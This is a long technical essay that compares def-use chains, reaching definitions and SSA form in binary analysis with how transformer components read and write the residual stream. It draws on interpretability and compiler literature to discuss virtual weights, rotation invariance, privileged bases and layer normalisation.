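# Def-use chains in binaries compared with reads and writes in a transformer's residual stream

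## Definitions and uses in a binary, reads and writes in a transformer

A def-use chain links a definition, an instruction that sets the value of a register or memory cell, to all of its uses, the instructions that can read that value. Compilers build these chains to optimise programs. Reverse engineers build them to find out how a program works when they have its binary (the machine instructions that the processor runs) but not its source code.

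The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, raises a similar problem. Its components add vectors to a shared store, the residual stream, and later components read their input from it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights, want to know which earlier writes a given component depends on. Compiler writers have studied their version of this problem since the early 1970s and know fairly precisely which parts are easy.

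### Registers, definitions and kills

A processor does most of its work on registers, a small set of named storage slots inside the chip. On the x86 processors found in many PCs and servers, these include eax, ebx and ecx, each 32 bits wide. Other data is stored in memory, a long row of bytes that instructions reach by numerical address. A binary usually doesn't keep the source code's variable names, such as "price" or "total", so an analyst has to follow values through registers and addresses.

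Five instructions are enough to show the main ideas:

```
(1) mov eax, 0x1200
(2) mov ebx, 0x34
(3) add eax, ebx
(4) mov al, 0xFF
(5) mov ecx, eax
```

The instruction `mov` copies its right-hand operand into its left-hand one. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which two digits make one byte, or eight bits. Line 1 defines eax and line 2 defines ebx. Line 3 uses both registers, then redefines eax as their sum, 0x1234. This kills the definition in line 1, because eax has been overwritten and no later instruction can read 0x1200 from it. The old value still has an influence, but only through the sum. Def-use chains record that influence in two steps, from line 1 to line 3 and from line 3 to whatever reads eax next.

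Line 4 writes to al, which is the lowest eight bits of eax, not a separate register. According to AMD's architecture manual (2007), an instruction that writes an 8-bit or 16-bit part of a register leaves the other bits unchanged. Line 4 therefore kills one byte of the definition in line 3 and leaves the other three intact. By contrast, on a 64-bit processor, where eax is the lower half of a larger register, rax, writing eax sets the upper half of rax to zero.

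| After line | Value of eax | Source of bits 8–31 | Source of bits 0–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x00001200 | line 1 | line 1 |
| 3 | 0x00001234 | line 3 | line 3 |
| 4 | 0x000012FF | line 3 | line 4 |

Line 5 reads 0x12FF. Bits 0–7 come from line 4 and the rest from line 3, so this use has two definitions, and both contribute at once.

Analysis tools handle the overlap by describing storage in bytes. Ghidra, a widely used reverse-engineering suite, first translates machine code into a simpler language called p-code. According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts*, p-code identifies each stored value by an address space, an offset and a size, so eax and al are two overlapping byte ranges. P-code also has one operation that extracts bytes from a value and another that joins two values end to end. In Ghidra's notation, the value that line 5 reads is CONCAT31(SUB43(eax,1), 0xFF), where eax stands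 for the sum from line 3. This expression takes the upper three bytes of the sum, 0x000012, and attaches the byte 0xFF. Once an analyst splits the register this way, each piece has exactly one definition again.

An instruction can also read a register without its result depending on the register's value. For example, compilers often clear a register by XORing it with itself, which gives zero whatever the register held. In *Data Flows in You*, a benchmark of data-flow tools for binaries, Weideman, Arasteh and colleagues (2025) delete the incoming links of such instructions because no information passes through them.

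### Reaching definitions

In straight-line code, an analyst can find the source of a value by reading upwards, but branches and loops require a more systematic method. A definition reaches a point in the program if some path leads from the definition to that point without an intervening kill. The standard way to compute which definitions reach each point starts by dividing the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that control enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. The blocks and the arrows showing where control can go next form the control-flow graph.

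Each block b has two fixed sets. GEN[b] contains the definitions inside b that survive to its end, and KILL[b] contains the definitions elsewhere in the program that b overwrites. Two equations then connect the blocks:

IN[b] = ⋃ OUT[p], taken over all predecessors p of b

OUT[b] = GEN[b] ∪ (IN[b] − KILL[b])

The definitions that reach the start of a block are those that leave any block from which control can pass directly to it. The definitions that leave a block are its own plus the incoming ones that it does not kill.

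If the program has a loop, these equations are circular, since a block inside the loop is among its own indirect predecessors. They can be solved by starting with a guess and correcting it. A University of Texas lecture, *More Data Flow Analysis*, gives the usual procedure. It sets every OUT[b] to GEN[b] and puts all the blocks on a worklist. It then takes one block off the list at a time, recomputes its IN and OUT, and puts its successors back on the list if its OUT has changed. When the list is empty, the sets are at a fixed point, meaning that another round would change nothing. The procedure always halts because the OUT sets only grow, and with B blocks and D definitions they can grow at most B × D times in all.

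The general form of this method comes from Kildall's *A unified approach to global program optimization* (1973). Kildall noticed that many analyses differ only in how they model a block's effect on the information passing through it and how they combine information that arrives along different paths. His algorithm takes both as parameters. He proved that it always halts and that its result does not depend on the order in which it visits the blocks.

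One of Kildall's examples shows why a single pass is not enough. A program sets c to 0 before a loop. Inside the loop, it computes e := b + c and later sets c to 4. On the first pass, only the definition c := 0 has reached the sum, so c looks like a constant. When the analysis carries information from the end of the loop back to the start, c := 4 reaches the sum too. Kildall was looking for constants, which must hold on every path, so he took the intersection of the information from all paths, which removed c. An analysis of reaching definitions takes the union instead, because a definition needs only one path to reach a use, and it finds two possible sources for c in the sum.

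### A branch, and how SSA records it

The five-line program needs only a small change to show the same thing without a loop. Suppose that it skips line 4 whenever the register edx is zero:

```
(1)  mov eax, 0x1200
(2)  mov ebx, 0x34
(3)  add eax, ebx
     test edx, edx
     jz  L5            ; jump to L5 if edx is zero
(4)  mov al, 0xFF
L5:
(5)  mov ecx, eax
```

Block A now runs from line 1 to the jump, block B is line 4, and block C begins at L5. 3H denotes the part of line 3's definition that covers bits 8–31, and 3L denotes the part that covers bits 0–7. Line 1's definition is killed inside block A, so it can be left out of the sets.

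| Block | IN | GEN | KILL | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2, 3H, 3L | 4 | 2, 3H, 3L |
| B | 2, 3H, 3L | 4 | 3L | 2, 3H, 4 |
| C | 2, 3H, 3L, 4 | 5 | none | 2, 3H, 3L, 4, 5 |

Line 5 reads 0x1234 if edx is zero and 0x12FF otherwise. The upper 24 bits of that value have one possible definition, 3H. The lowest byte has two, 3L and 4, and an analyst who doesn't know edx must keep both. Exactly one of them supplies the byte in any given run, whereas in the overlap between al and eax, two definitions jointly made up one value.

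Static single assignment (SSA) form makes such alternatives explicit by rewriting the program so that every variable has exactly one definition and each use refers to exactly one definition. *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph* (Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues, 1991) gives the standard method for constructing it. Each assignment to a variable gets a new numbered name, which later uses of that value share. Where two paths carrying different versions of a variable join, the translation inserts an artificial assignment, the phi function. A phi function has one operand for each incoming arrow in the control-flow graph, and its value is the operand for the arrow that control followed. In the example, the low byte of the sum becomes al₁ and the constant 0xFF becomes al₂. The translation adds the line al₃ = φ(al₁, al₂) at L5, and line 5 then reads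 al₃ along with the upper bits of the sum.

Placing a phi function for every variable at every join would be safe but wasteful. Cytron and colleagues showed that it is enough to look at the dominance frontier of each assignment, the first blocks along any path from the assignment that control can also reach without passing through it. Block C is in the dominance frontier of block B because control can also jump to C straight from A. SSA form can also need far fewer links than def-use chains. A variable with D definitions and U uses may have D × U def-use chains, whereas Cytron and colleagues put the limit in SSA form at E, the number of edges in the control-flow graph. If ten branches each set a variable and ten instructions after the join each read it, there are a hundred direct links. A phi function reduces these to twenty, ten in and ten out.

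Tools other than compilers also use SSA. Ghidra, for example, converts each function to SSA form before any further analysis, and its p-code has a phi operation called MULTIEQUAL.

### Live ranges

Reaching-definitions analysis works forward from writes, while liveness analysis works backward from reads. A value is live at a point if some later instruction may use it, and its live range is the stretch of program over which this holds. In the straight-line version of the example, the value in ebx is live from line 2 to line 3. The upper three bytes of the sum are live from line 3 to line 5, but the lowest byte is dead as soon as it is written, because line 4 overwrites it before anything reads it. With the branch, the lowest byte is live too, because line 5 reads it on one of the two paths.

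The equations resemble those for reaching definitions, but information flows against the direction of control. A variable is live at the start of a block if the block uses it before assigning to it, or if it is live at the end of the block and the block does not assign to it. The same iteration to a fixed point solves them. Kildall's paper already included an analysis of this type for expressions.

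A compiler can put two variables in the same register as long as their live ranges do not overlap. A reverse engineer may therefore find that eax holds a price early in a function and a loop counter later. When Ghidra groups the separate values in a function into the variables it shows the user, it likewise never merges two values whose live ranges intersect. At any moment, then, a given bit of a register belongs to one value.

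### Memory, and strong and weak updates

So far every location has been named in the instruction itself, which is why Weideman and colleagues regard linking definitions and uses as trivial for registers and leave registers out of their tests. Memory is harder, because an instruction can compute the address it uses. After an instruction stores a byte at the address in register rdi, a load from [rdi] certainly reads that byte, and a load from [rdi−8] certainly does not. A load from [rdi+rsi] reads it only if rsi is zero, which may depend on the program's input. Deciding whether two addresses refer to the same cell is called the aliasing problem, and no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

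Whether an analyst can treat a write as killing an earlier definition depends on how precisely the address is known. If the address can only refer to one particular cell, the write is a strong update, which replaces the cell's contents and kills the earlier definition. If the address could refer to any of several cells, the write changes only one of them. The safe choice is then a weak update, which adds the new definition to every candidate cell and kills nothing, so both old and new definitions reach later uses.

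Balakrishnan and Reps (2004), in *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables*, make this distinction without source code. They divide memory into abstract locations, each running from one address or stack offset that appears in the code up to the next, and estimate which values each location can hold. They permit a strong update only if the write covers exactly one abstract location in full, the location is outside the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs), and the surrounding procedure is not recursive. On the heap or in a recursive procedure, one abstract location may stand for many real cells, and a write to one leaves the others unchanged. If a write covers only part of a location, as a write to al covers only part of eax, the analysis records that the location may hold any value.

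Balakrishnan and Reps use a running example in which a loop fills the two halves of a ten-element array, using a separate instruction for each half, and the program then returns the first element. The pointer to the first half is in eax and increases by four bytes on each iteration. If the analysis finds no upper limit for eax, the cells that the write may overwrite include the whole array and even the procedure's return address. Balakrishnan and Reps recover the limit from an arithmetic relation between eax, the stack pointer and the loop counter, which stops at five. Even before that refinement, their reaching definitions link the returned element only to the instruction that fills the first half of the array, not to the one that fills the second.

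The open-source Python framework angr analyses binaries and includes a current implementation of the textbook method. Its reaching-definitions analysis works on a function or a single block and produces def-use chains and liveness information. For each write, angr calls kill_and_add_definition, which removes the existing definitions of the register or memory location and records the new one and its place in the code. The routine also adds a graph edge from each definition that the instruction used to the new definition. By default, the analysis stops after 30 iterations. In the documentation, one developer writes that memory aliasing is "definitely a problem" and that they have forgotten how the code resolves it.

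Weideman and colleagues tested how well analysis tools find def-use links through memory, using 277,072 small binaries that each contain one write to memory and one read from it. In the cases with a definite answer, angr found every link that always exists, but it also reported a link in all 12,988 heap cases where none can exist and in about a fifth of the impossible cases on the stack. Ghidra missed almost every real link because it treats nearly all memory addresses as different. Three extensions to angr's model raised recall, the share of real links that the analysis finds, from 40% to 99%, and precision, the share of reported links that are real, from 13% to 32%. Some links counted as false may be real, because the true links for real programs had to be established from test runs, which do not cover every path. Even so, def-use chains through memory are approximations even in the field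 that invented them, and any comparison with transformers should start from that rather than from the simpler case of registers.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same in every layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

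The model begins by looking up an initial vector x₀ for the token, its embedding. After that, each component computes an output from the current vector and adds it on. After n components the residual stream is

xₙ = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where oₖ is the output of component k. At the end, a last matrix converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The stream itself does no computing. It is a running total, and no component can replace what is in it. What a component has written stays in the total unless a later one adds something that cancels it.

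Components read the stream through a linear projection, which means that they multiply it by a matrix of weights. The simplest case is a component that reads along a single direction r. What it receives is the dot product

r·xₙ = r·x₀ + r·o₁ + … + r·oₙ

so the read splits exactly into one contribution from each earlier write. Take a stream with three dimensions that starts at (1, 0, 0). One component adds (0, 2, 0) and another adds (0, −0.5, 1), which gives (1, 1.5, 1). A later component that reads along (0, 1, 0) receives 1.5, made up of 2 from one write and −0.5 from the other. Had these been two `mov` instructions to the same register, the reader would have found −0.5 and no trace of the 2. Because both writing and reading are linear, one can also multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one and obtain a direct connection between the two, a virtual weight.

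Most models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the neighbouring weights, which accounts for all of it except a scaling factor that varies with the input. The contributions to the stream keep their relative sizes, but their absolute sizes depend on everything else in the stream.

Transformers alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently. At the position of token i, a head computes

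h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The matrix W_V reads a short vector, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, from the stream of each source token j. The attention pattern Aᵢⱼ consists of positive numbers that add up to one for each i and set how much of each source token's vector goes into the mixture. The matrix W_O then projects the mixture back to full length, and the head adds it to the stream of token i. Since W_O and W_V always occur together, their product can be treated as a single matrix, the OV matrix, which determines what the head moves. Because the vector between them is short, a head of 128 dimensions in a stream of, say, 8,192 can write to at most 128 independent directions, which span its write subspace, and the values it moves come from at most 128 as well.

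A separate product of weights, the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The head scores each pair of tokens by xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores for token i into the positive fractions Aᵢⱼ. A head therefore reads the stream through W_Q at the destination token and through W_K and W_V at the source tokens. To separate where a head attends from what information it moves, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves all the attention patterns, and runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, every head is a linear map. If one sets layer normalisation aside, the whole path from input tokens to output scores is also linear in a model made only of attention layers.

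An attention pattern resembles a computed address in a binary, such as [rdi+rsi], because the source of the data depends on values that exist only at run time. But a load instruction reads from one address, whereas an attention head reads a weighted blend of all unmasked tokens, since softmax gives each of them some weight.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. They typically have four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and passes the result through a non-linear activation function. It then multiplies its output weights by the resulting number and adds them to the stream. An analyst can divide the input to the activation function into contributions from earlier writes, as before, but can't divide the output this way. The function acts on the total, so the effect of one contribution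 depends on the size of the others. Partly for this reason, Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, and they call their limited understanding of these layers a major weakness of their work.

Transformers are simpler than binaries in that they contain no jumps. Every component runs on every token in an order fixed by the architecture, so the control-flow graph is a straight line and needs no phi functions.

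### Features, and the search for variables

Locations are harder to define in a transformer than in a binary, where eax is a physical place with a name. One could rotate the whole residual stream space, adjust every matrix that reads or writes it to compensate, and obtain a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers in every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. If the model stores something in the stream, there is no reason to expect it in any single coordinate.

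Interpretability researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a word being plural, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Olah (2022) concedes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition is hard to find. Requiring a property that people can articulate would rule out features that humans do not understand, while accepting any function of the input would let in arbitrary mixtures such as "car and cat". Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units a representation decomposes into, and admits that this definition is fuzzier.

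The same essay contains the best-known statement of the analogy between networks and binaries, in a short table. The table matches the program binary with the network's parameters, the processor or virtual machine with the network's architecture, the program's memory with a layer's activations, and a variable or memory location with a neuron or feature direction. Olah reasons from the last pair that a statement like y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and that a network's weights are equally meaningless until one understands the activations they connect. Reverse engineers have to segment memory into variables before they can interpret it, and Olah considers the equivalent step for activations to be arguably the central task of the field.

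The segments may be visible from the start in neurons, because an activation function operates on each neuron separately. This encourages the model to align features with neurons, much as byte-sized instructions encourage programmers to keep one thing per byte. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated properties, which Olah considers a serious obstacle. The residual stream has no similar pressure to align features with its individual dimensions, and a model may also store more features in it than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

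*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's write-up of a conversation with Itay Yona, who specializes in reverse engineering software and hardware. They found much in common between the fields, including the search for recurring motifs and the division between studying code without running it and watching it run. Yona also sees a difference, which the notes call a "big disanalogy". Finding the representations in a network takes a great deal of work, whereas in software the most important representations are those of the inputs, which are easy and standard. For example, a program that opens an image will store a height and a width and will probably decompress the data. Decompression involves floating-point multiplication, which is rare enough elsewhere to help identify the routine.

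Yona's remark is about inputs, and extending it to every variable would overstate software's advantage. Balakrishnan and Reps needed an elaborate analysis to recover something close to variables from memory, and some of their abstract locations covered only half of an array. But they could start from the fixed addresses and stack offsets that compilers leave in the instructions, which mark where one variable ends and the next begins. An attention head's weights contain no comparable marks. They determine which subspace the head reads, with up to 128 dimensions in the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, but not which directions within it carry separate features.

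## Virtual weights: how strongly a later component reads an earlier write

An analyst who does not yet know a model's features can still link its components to one another. A read along a single direction splits exactly into one contribution per earlier write, and the same holds for a component's full matrix of input weights, W_in:

W_in xₙ = W_in x₀ + W_in o₁ + W_in o₂ + … + W_in oₙ

Because writes only add to the residual stream, every KILL set in a transformer's reaching-definitions equations is empty, and OUT[b] is IN[b] plus whatever b writes. A transformer also has no jumps, so a single pass is enough to find that every earlier write reaches every later read. The resulting list of links is complete, but an untrained model with random weights has the same list, so an analyst learns nothing from it about what the model does.

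The list of links is also long. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't read each other's output, so there are 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads in each, or 9,504 pairs of heads in all. Each later head reads through separate query, key and value weights, which makes 28,512 links. There are about 623 million links between individual MLP neurons. Every write to the residual stream reaches every later read, so the analyst needs to measure how much of a read comes from each write, rather than ask whether a definition reaches a use, as in a binary.

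### The weight of a link

A component's output is itself a product. Component k computes some numbers aₖ, which are neuron activations in an MLP layer and a mixture of value vectors in a head. It then multiplies them by its output weights, W_out. Its term in a later read is therefore

W_in oₖ = (W_in W_out) aₖ

The bracket contains only weights and is the virtual weight between the two components. It stays fixed after training, while aₖ changes from token to token. Between two neurons, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product of the writing neuron's output weights and the reading neuron's input weights. Between larger components, it is a matrix. The product doesn't include the layers in between, so a neuron in layer 2 is connected to one in layer 40 as directly as to one in layer 3.

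In a four-dimensional stream that starts at zero, neuron A writes 3·(1, 0, 0, 0) and neuron B writes 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), where 3 and 2 are the activations and the vectors are the output weights. The stream is now (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0). A reader with input weights (1, 0, 0, 0) has a virtual weight of 1 with A and 0.6 with B. It receives 3 × 1 = 3 from A and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from B, combined into a single input of 4.2.

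A reader with different input weights could receive A's write without B's. With weights (1, −0.75, 0, 0), its virtual weight with A is still 1, but its virtual weight with B is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it receives exactly 3. Two components that read the same stream vector can therefore depend on different writers. Registers have no counterpart to this, because any instruction that read eax at a given point would get the same value from the same definitions.

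A virtual weight alone does not measure the strength of a link, because it leaves out the writer's activation. If A's output weights were half as large and its activation twice as large, A would write the same vector, but its virtual weight with the first reader would fall to 0.5. A neuron that never activates contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights. For a particular run, the analyst can multiply the virtual weight by the activation. Comparing links from the weights alone requires normalisation, which composition scores provide for pairs of heads.

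The simplest virtual weight in any transformer links the embedding matrix W_E directly to W_U, which turns the final stream into next-token scores. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with no layers, the product W_U W_E is the whole model and can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. The same product remains as one term in larger models, where it often seems to cover pairs that general grammatical rules do not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". It is easy to interpret because it connects tokens to tokens, whereas most other virtual weights connect neurons or head dimensions whose meaning is unknown.

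Elhage and colleagues prefer studying virtual weights to studying the residual stream directly. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are about 100 earlier neurons and 100 later neurons for every dimension of the stream. They expect a vector shared by so many neurons to be unusually hard to interpret. Virtual weights let them analyze the connections between components without first interpreting the vector.

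### No registers in the architecture

In the example, A's value appears to be stored in the first coordinate only because of the choice of coordinates. Suppose we rotate the first two dimensions, replacing every pair (u, v) with (0.6u + 0.8v, −0.8u + 0.6v), and apply the same rotation to all the weights.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| A's output weights | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) |
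| B's output weights | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Reader's input weights | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) |
| Stream | (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | (3.8, −2.4, 0, 0) |
| Virtual weight with A | 1 | 1 |
| Virtual weight with B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value read | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first coordinate now seems to belong to B, but the virtual weights and the value read are the same as before. This holds for any rotation matrix R. Output weights become R W_out and input weights become W_in Rᵀ, and because RᵀR is the identity, their product is still W_in W_out. The same R must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) explains, because they all share one stream. A programmer could likewise swap two registers throughout a program, but each value would still be in a single register, whereas a rotation can spread a value over every coordinate.

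Without layer normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse on the reading side. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so only transformations that preserve length leave the model unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the invariance for RMSNorm models and convert LayerNorm models to that form by moving the subtraction into the preceding output weights and the learned scale of each coordinate into the following input weights.

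SliceGPT then uses the invariance to shrink models. It rotates the activations to align the coordinates with the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters from two models with 66 and 70 billion parameters, and the models kept 99% of their performance on tasks they had not been tuned for. The much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. The whole loss comes from the deletion, since the rotation doesn't change the output. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to rotate the stream before rounding a model's numbers to four bits, which removes the extremely large values in a few coordinates.

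### Privileged coordinates in trained models

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other. Such values are hard to reconcile with a residual stream that has no preferred coordinates. If training picked directions arbitrarily, a feature would put only about 1/√d of its magnitude into each of the d coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outlier coordinates.

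As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it was almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

They then tested possible causes:

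- They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained.
- They multiplied a random rotation into the weights of the trained model, and its loss hardly changed. This supports the invariance even with the rounding errors of real hardware.
- They trained a model in which every read and every write passed through its own fixed random rotation. It learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of its stream was about 3.

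Transformers do not need privileged coordinates, although ordinary training produces them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed them to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. Adam scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's past gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

Later experiments support this suspicion but suggest a second cause, the learned scale for each coordinate in the normalisation step. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters developed no privileged basis when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not scale each weight's update separately. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and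 between 3 and 5 with SGD. A version of Adam that computes its updates in randomly rotated coordinates reduced the kurtosis to 3.0. When they gave the normalisation step a separate learned scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose to 381 even with the rotated optimiser.

Both causes matter at larger scale too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without outliers. They used Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, with a single normalisation scale and an extra projection next to the embeddings. Changing only the optimiser was not enough to prevent outliers. In comparison runs, the full recipe gave an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, against 1,818.56 with Adam.

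The coordinates can also influence what a model learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on the same data in the same order. The models in each pair differed only by rotations inside attention heads, not of the whole stream. Each rotation was applied to a head's query and key weights together, which leaves its QK matrix unchanged. With SGD, the paired models stayed identical up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end their QK matrices differed by 56%.

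An outlier coordinate is the closest thing in the stream to a named register, because it stays in place across layers and inputs, but it seems to store very little. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), deleting the dominant coordinate from the input of one model's attention layers raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89, so a constant works almost as well as the actual values. Deleting the coordinate from only the query and key inputs raised perplexity to 280.51, while deleting it from only the value input raised it to 16.86. This difference is a good reason to count a head's three inputs as separate links.

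Apart from the outliers, we have little evidence that coordinates mean the same thing in different models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of feature directions from a model's activations, was trained on one copy and reconstructed another copy's stream less accurately than guessing the average would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it worked almost as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann has not repeated this on large models. Two compilers may also put the same variable in different registers, but an analyst can match the registers with a list of names, whereas matching two transformers takes a full matrix.

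Some directions in the residual stream may be special without being coordinates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) organises the stream around the output-matrix direction of the token that the model is about to predict. Most of the variation in the stream lies at 84 to 87 degrees to this direction, which is not very surprising because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. When Guda scrambled the highest-variance directions perpendicular to the prediction direction, the generated text first changed at token 1.17 on average, compared with token 22.86 for a random set of directions. Some of that gap is to be expected, because high-variance directions carry more of the signal. If the model's coordinate system is rotated, a direction like this rotates with it, so an analyst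 would have to find it through the weights that read it and not by its position in the vector.

### A shared scale for every read

The sum at the start of this section leaves out layer normalisation. With RMSNorm, and with the learned scales folded into W_in, the actual read is

W_in xₙ / s = (W_in x₀ + W_in o₁ + … + W_in oₙ) / s

where s is the root mean square of the whole stream vector. Every write affects s, including writes that the reader would otherwise ignore.

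In the earlier example, the stream (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0) has s = 2.25, and the reader along the first coordinate receives 4.2 / 2.25 = 1.87. If a third neuron, C, then writes 6·(0, 0, 1, 0), s rises to 3.75 and the reader receives only 4.2 / 3.75 = 1.12, even though C's virtual weight with the reader is zero.

| | Virtual weight | Share of the read without C | Share of the read with C |
|---|---|---|---|
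| A | 1 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 1.87 | 1.12 |

A still contributes two and a half times as much as B, but C has reduced the read by 40% even though C's virtual weight is zero.

Trained models appear to use this route. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outlier coordinates act mainly by changing s. In the models they examined, the learned scale for such a coordinate could be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so later components hardly read it directly. When they replaced normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the outliers shrank sharply, but the model trained less stably and performed worse. Clipping the outliers to 100 or below during training made an otherwise standard model diverge.

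Interpretability researchers usually freeze s, as *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes. They record its value from a normal run and treat it as a constant. This describes that run exactly, but it doesn't exactly predict what would happen without one of the writes, because removing a write would change s.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing the LayerNorm scale s. For each head in GPT-2 small, they estimated its direct effect on the score of the correct next token with s frozen, then measured the effect again by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recalculating s. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect.

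They also removed the source of the error by replacing the varying divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and training the model a little further after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered set of test texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version that kept normalisation. In the converted GPT-2 small, the frozen estimate and the recalculated one agreed exactly, so the error fell from 49% to zero.

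After conversion, the largest model failed badly on a handful of unusual texts, and all the models were overconfident. Part of the reason may be that conversion disables a group of "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have large output weights but shift the scores of all tokens about equally. Like C, they have little direct effect on which token scores highest and act through the shared scale. Replacing their activations with averages made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 medium but made no difference in the converted model. A converted model is therefore easier to analyse, but its computation is not quite the same as the original's. Baroni and colleagues have not yet tried the method on more recent models.

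### Non-linear components and Hewitt's objection

Even without normalisation, the sum describes only a component's input. Suppose the reader in the example is a neuron that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 4, and zero otherwise. With both A and B present, its input is 4.2 and its output is 0.2. The input falls to 1.2 without A and to 3 without B, and the output is zero in both cases. Removing either write therefore lowers the output by 0.2, so the two separate effects add up to twice the actual output. When B is absent, A has no effect, although its virtual weight is still 1.

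Baroni and colleagues found signs of this when they tested attribution patching. This method uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation, assuming that the model responds roughly linearly. It was no more accurate in the converted GPT-2 small than in the original. That points to the model's other non-linear parts, although many researchers had expected normalisation to be the main source of the method's errors.

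The computer scientist John Hewitt takes the criticism further in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in. It is a sum of the outputs of earlier layers, each with a weight of 1. But if someone adds a vector v to the stream in the middle of the model, every later layer receives a different input and writes something different, so the final stream does not simply change by v, or by any simple function of v. It is still a sum of layer outputs, but those outputs have changed, so the old ones do not predict it. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, with a weight of 1 for the most recent layer and 0 for all the others.

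His point about interventions is correct, so a virtual weight can't be read as the total influence of one component on another. If a later component B reads from A, removing A also changes what B writes. The comparison with other networks is a weaker objection. The 0s mean that a layer in such a network has only one direct writer, while the 1s in a transformer give GPT-2 small 28,512 direct links between heads to sort through.

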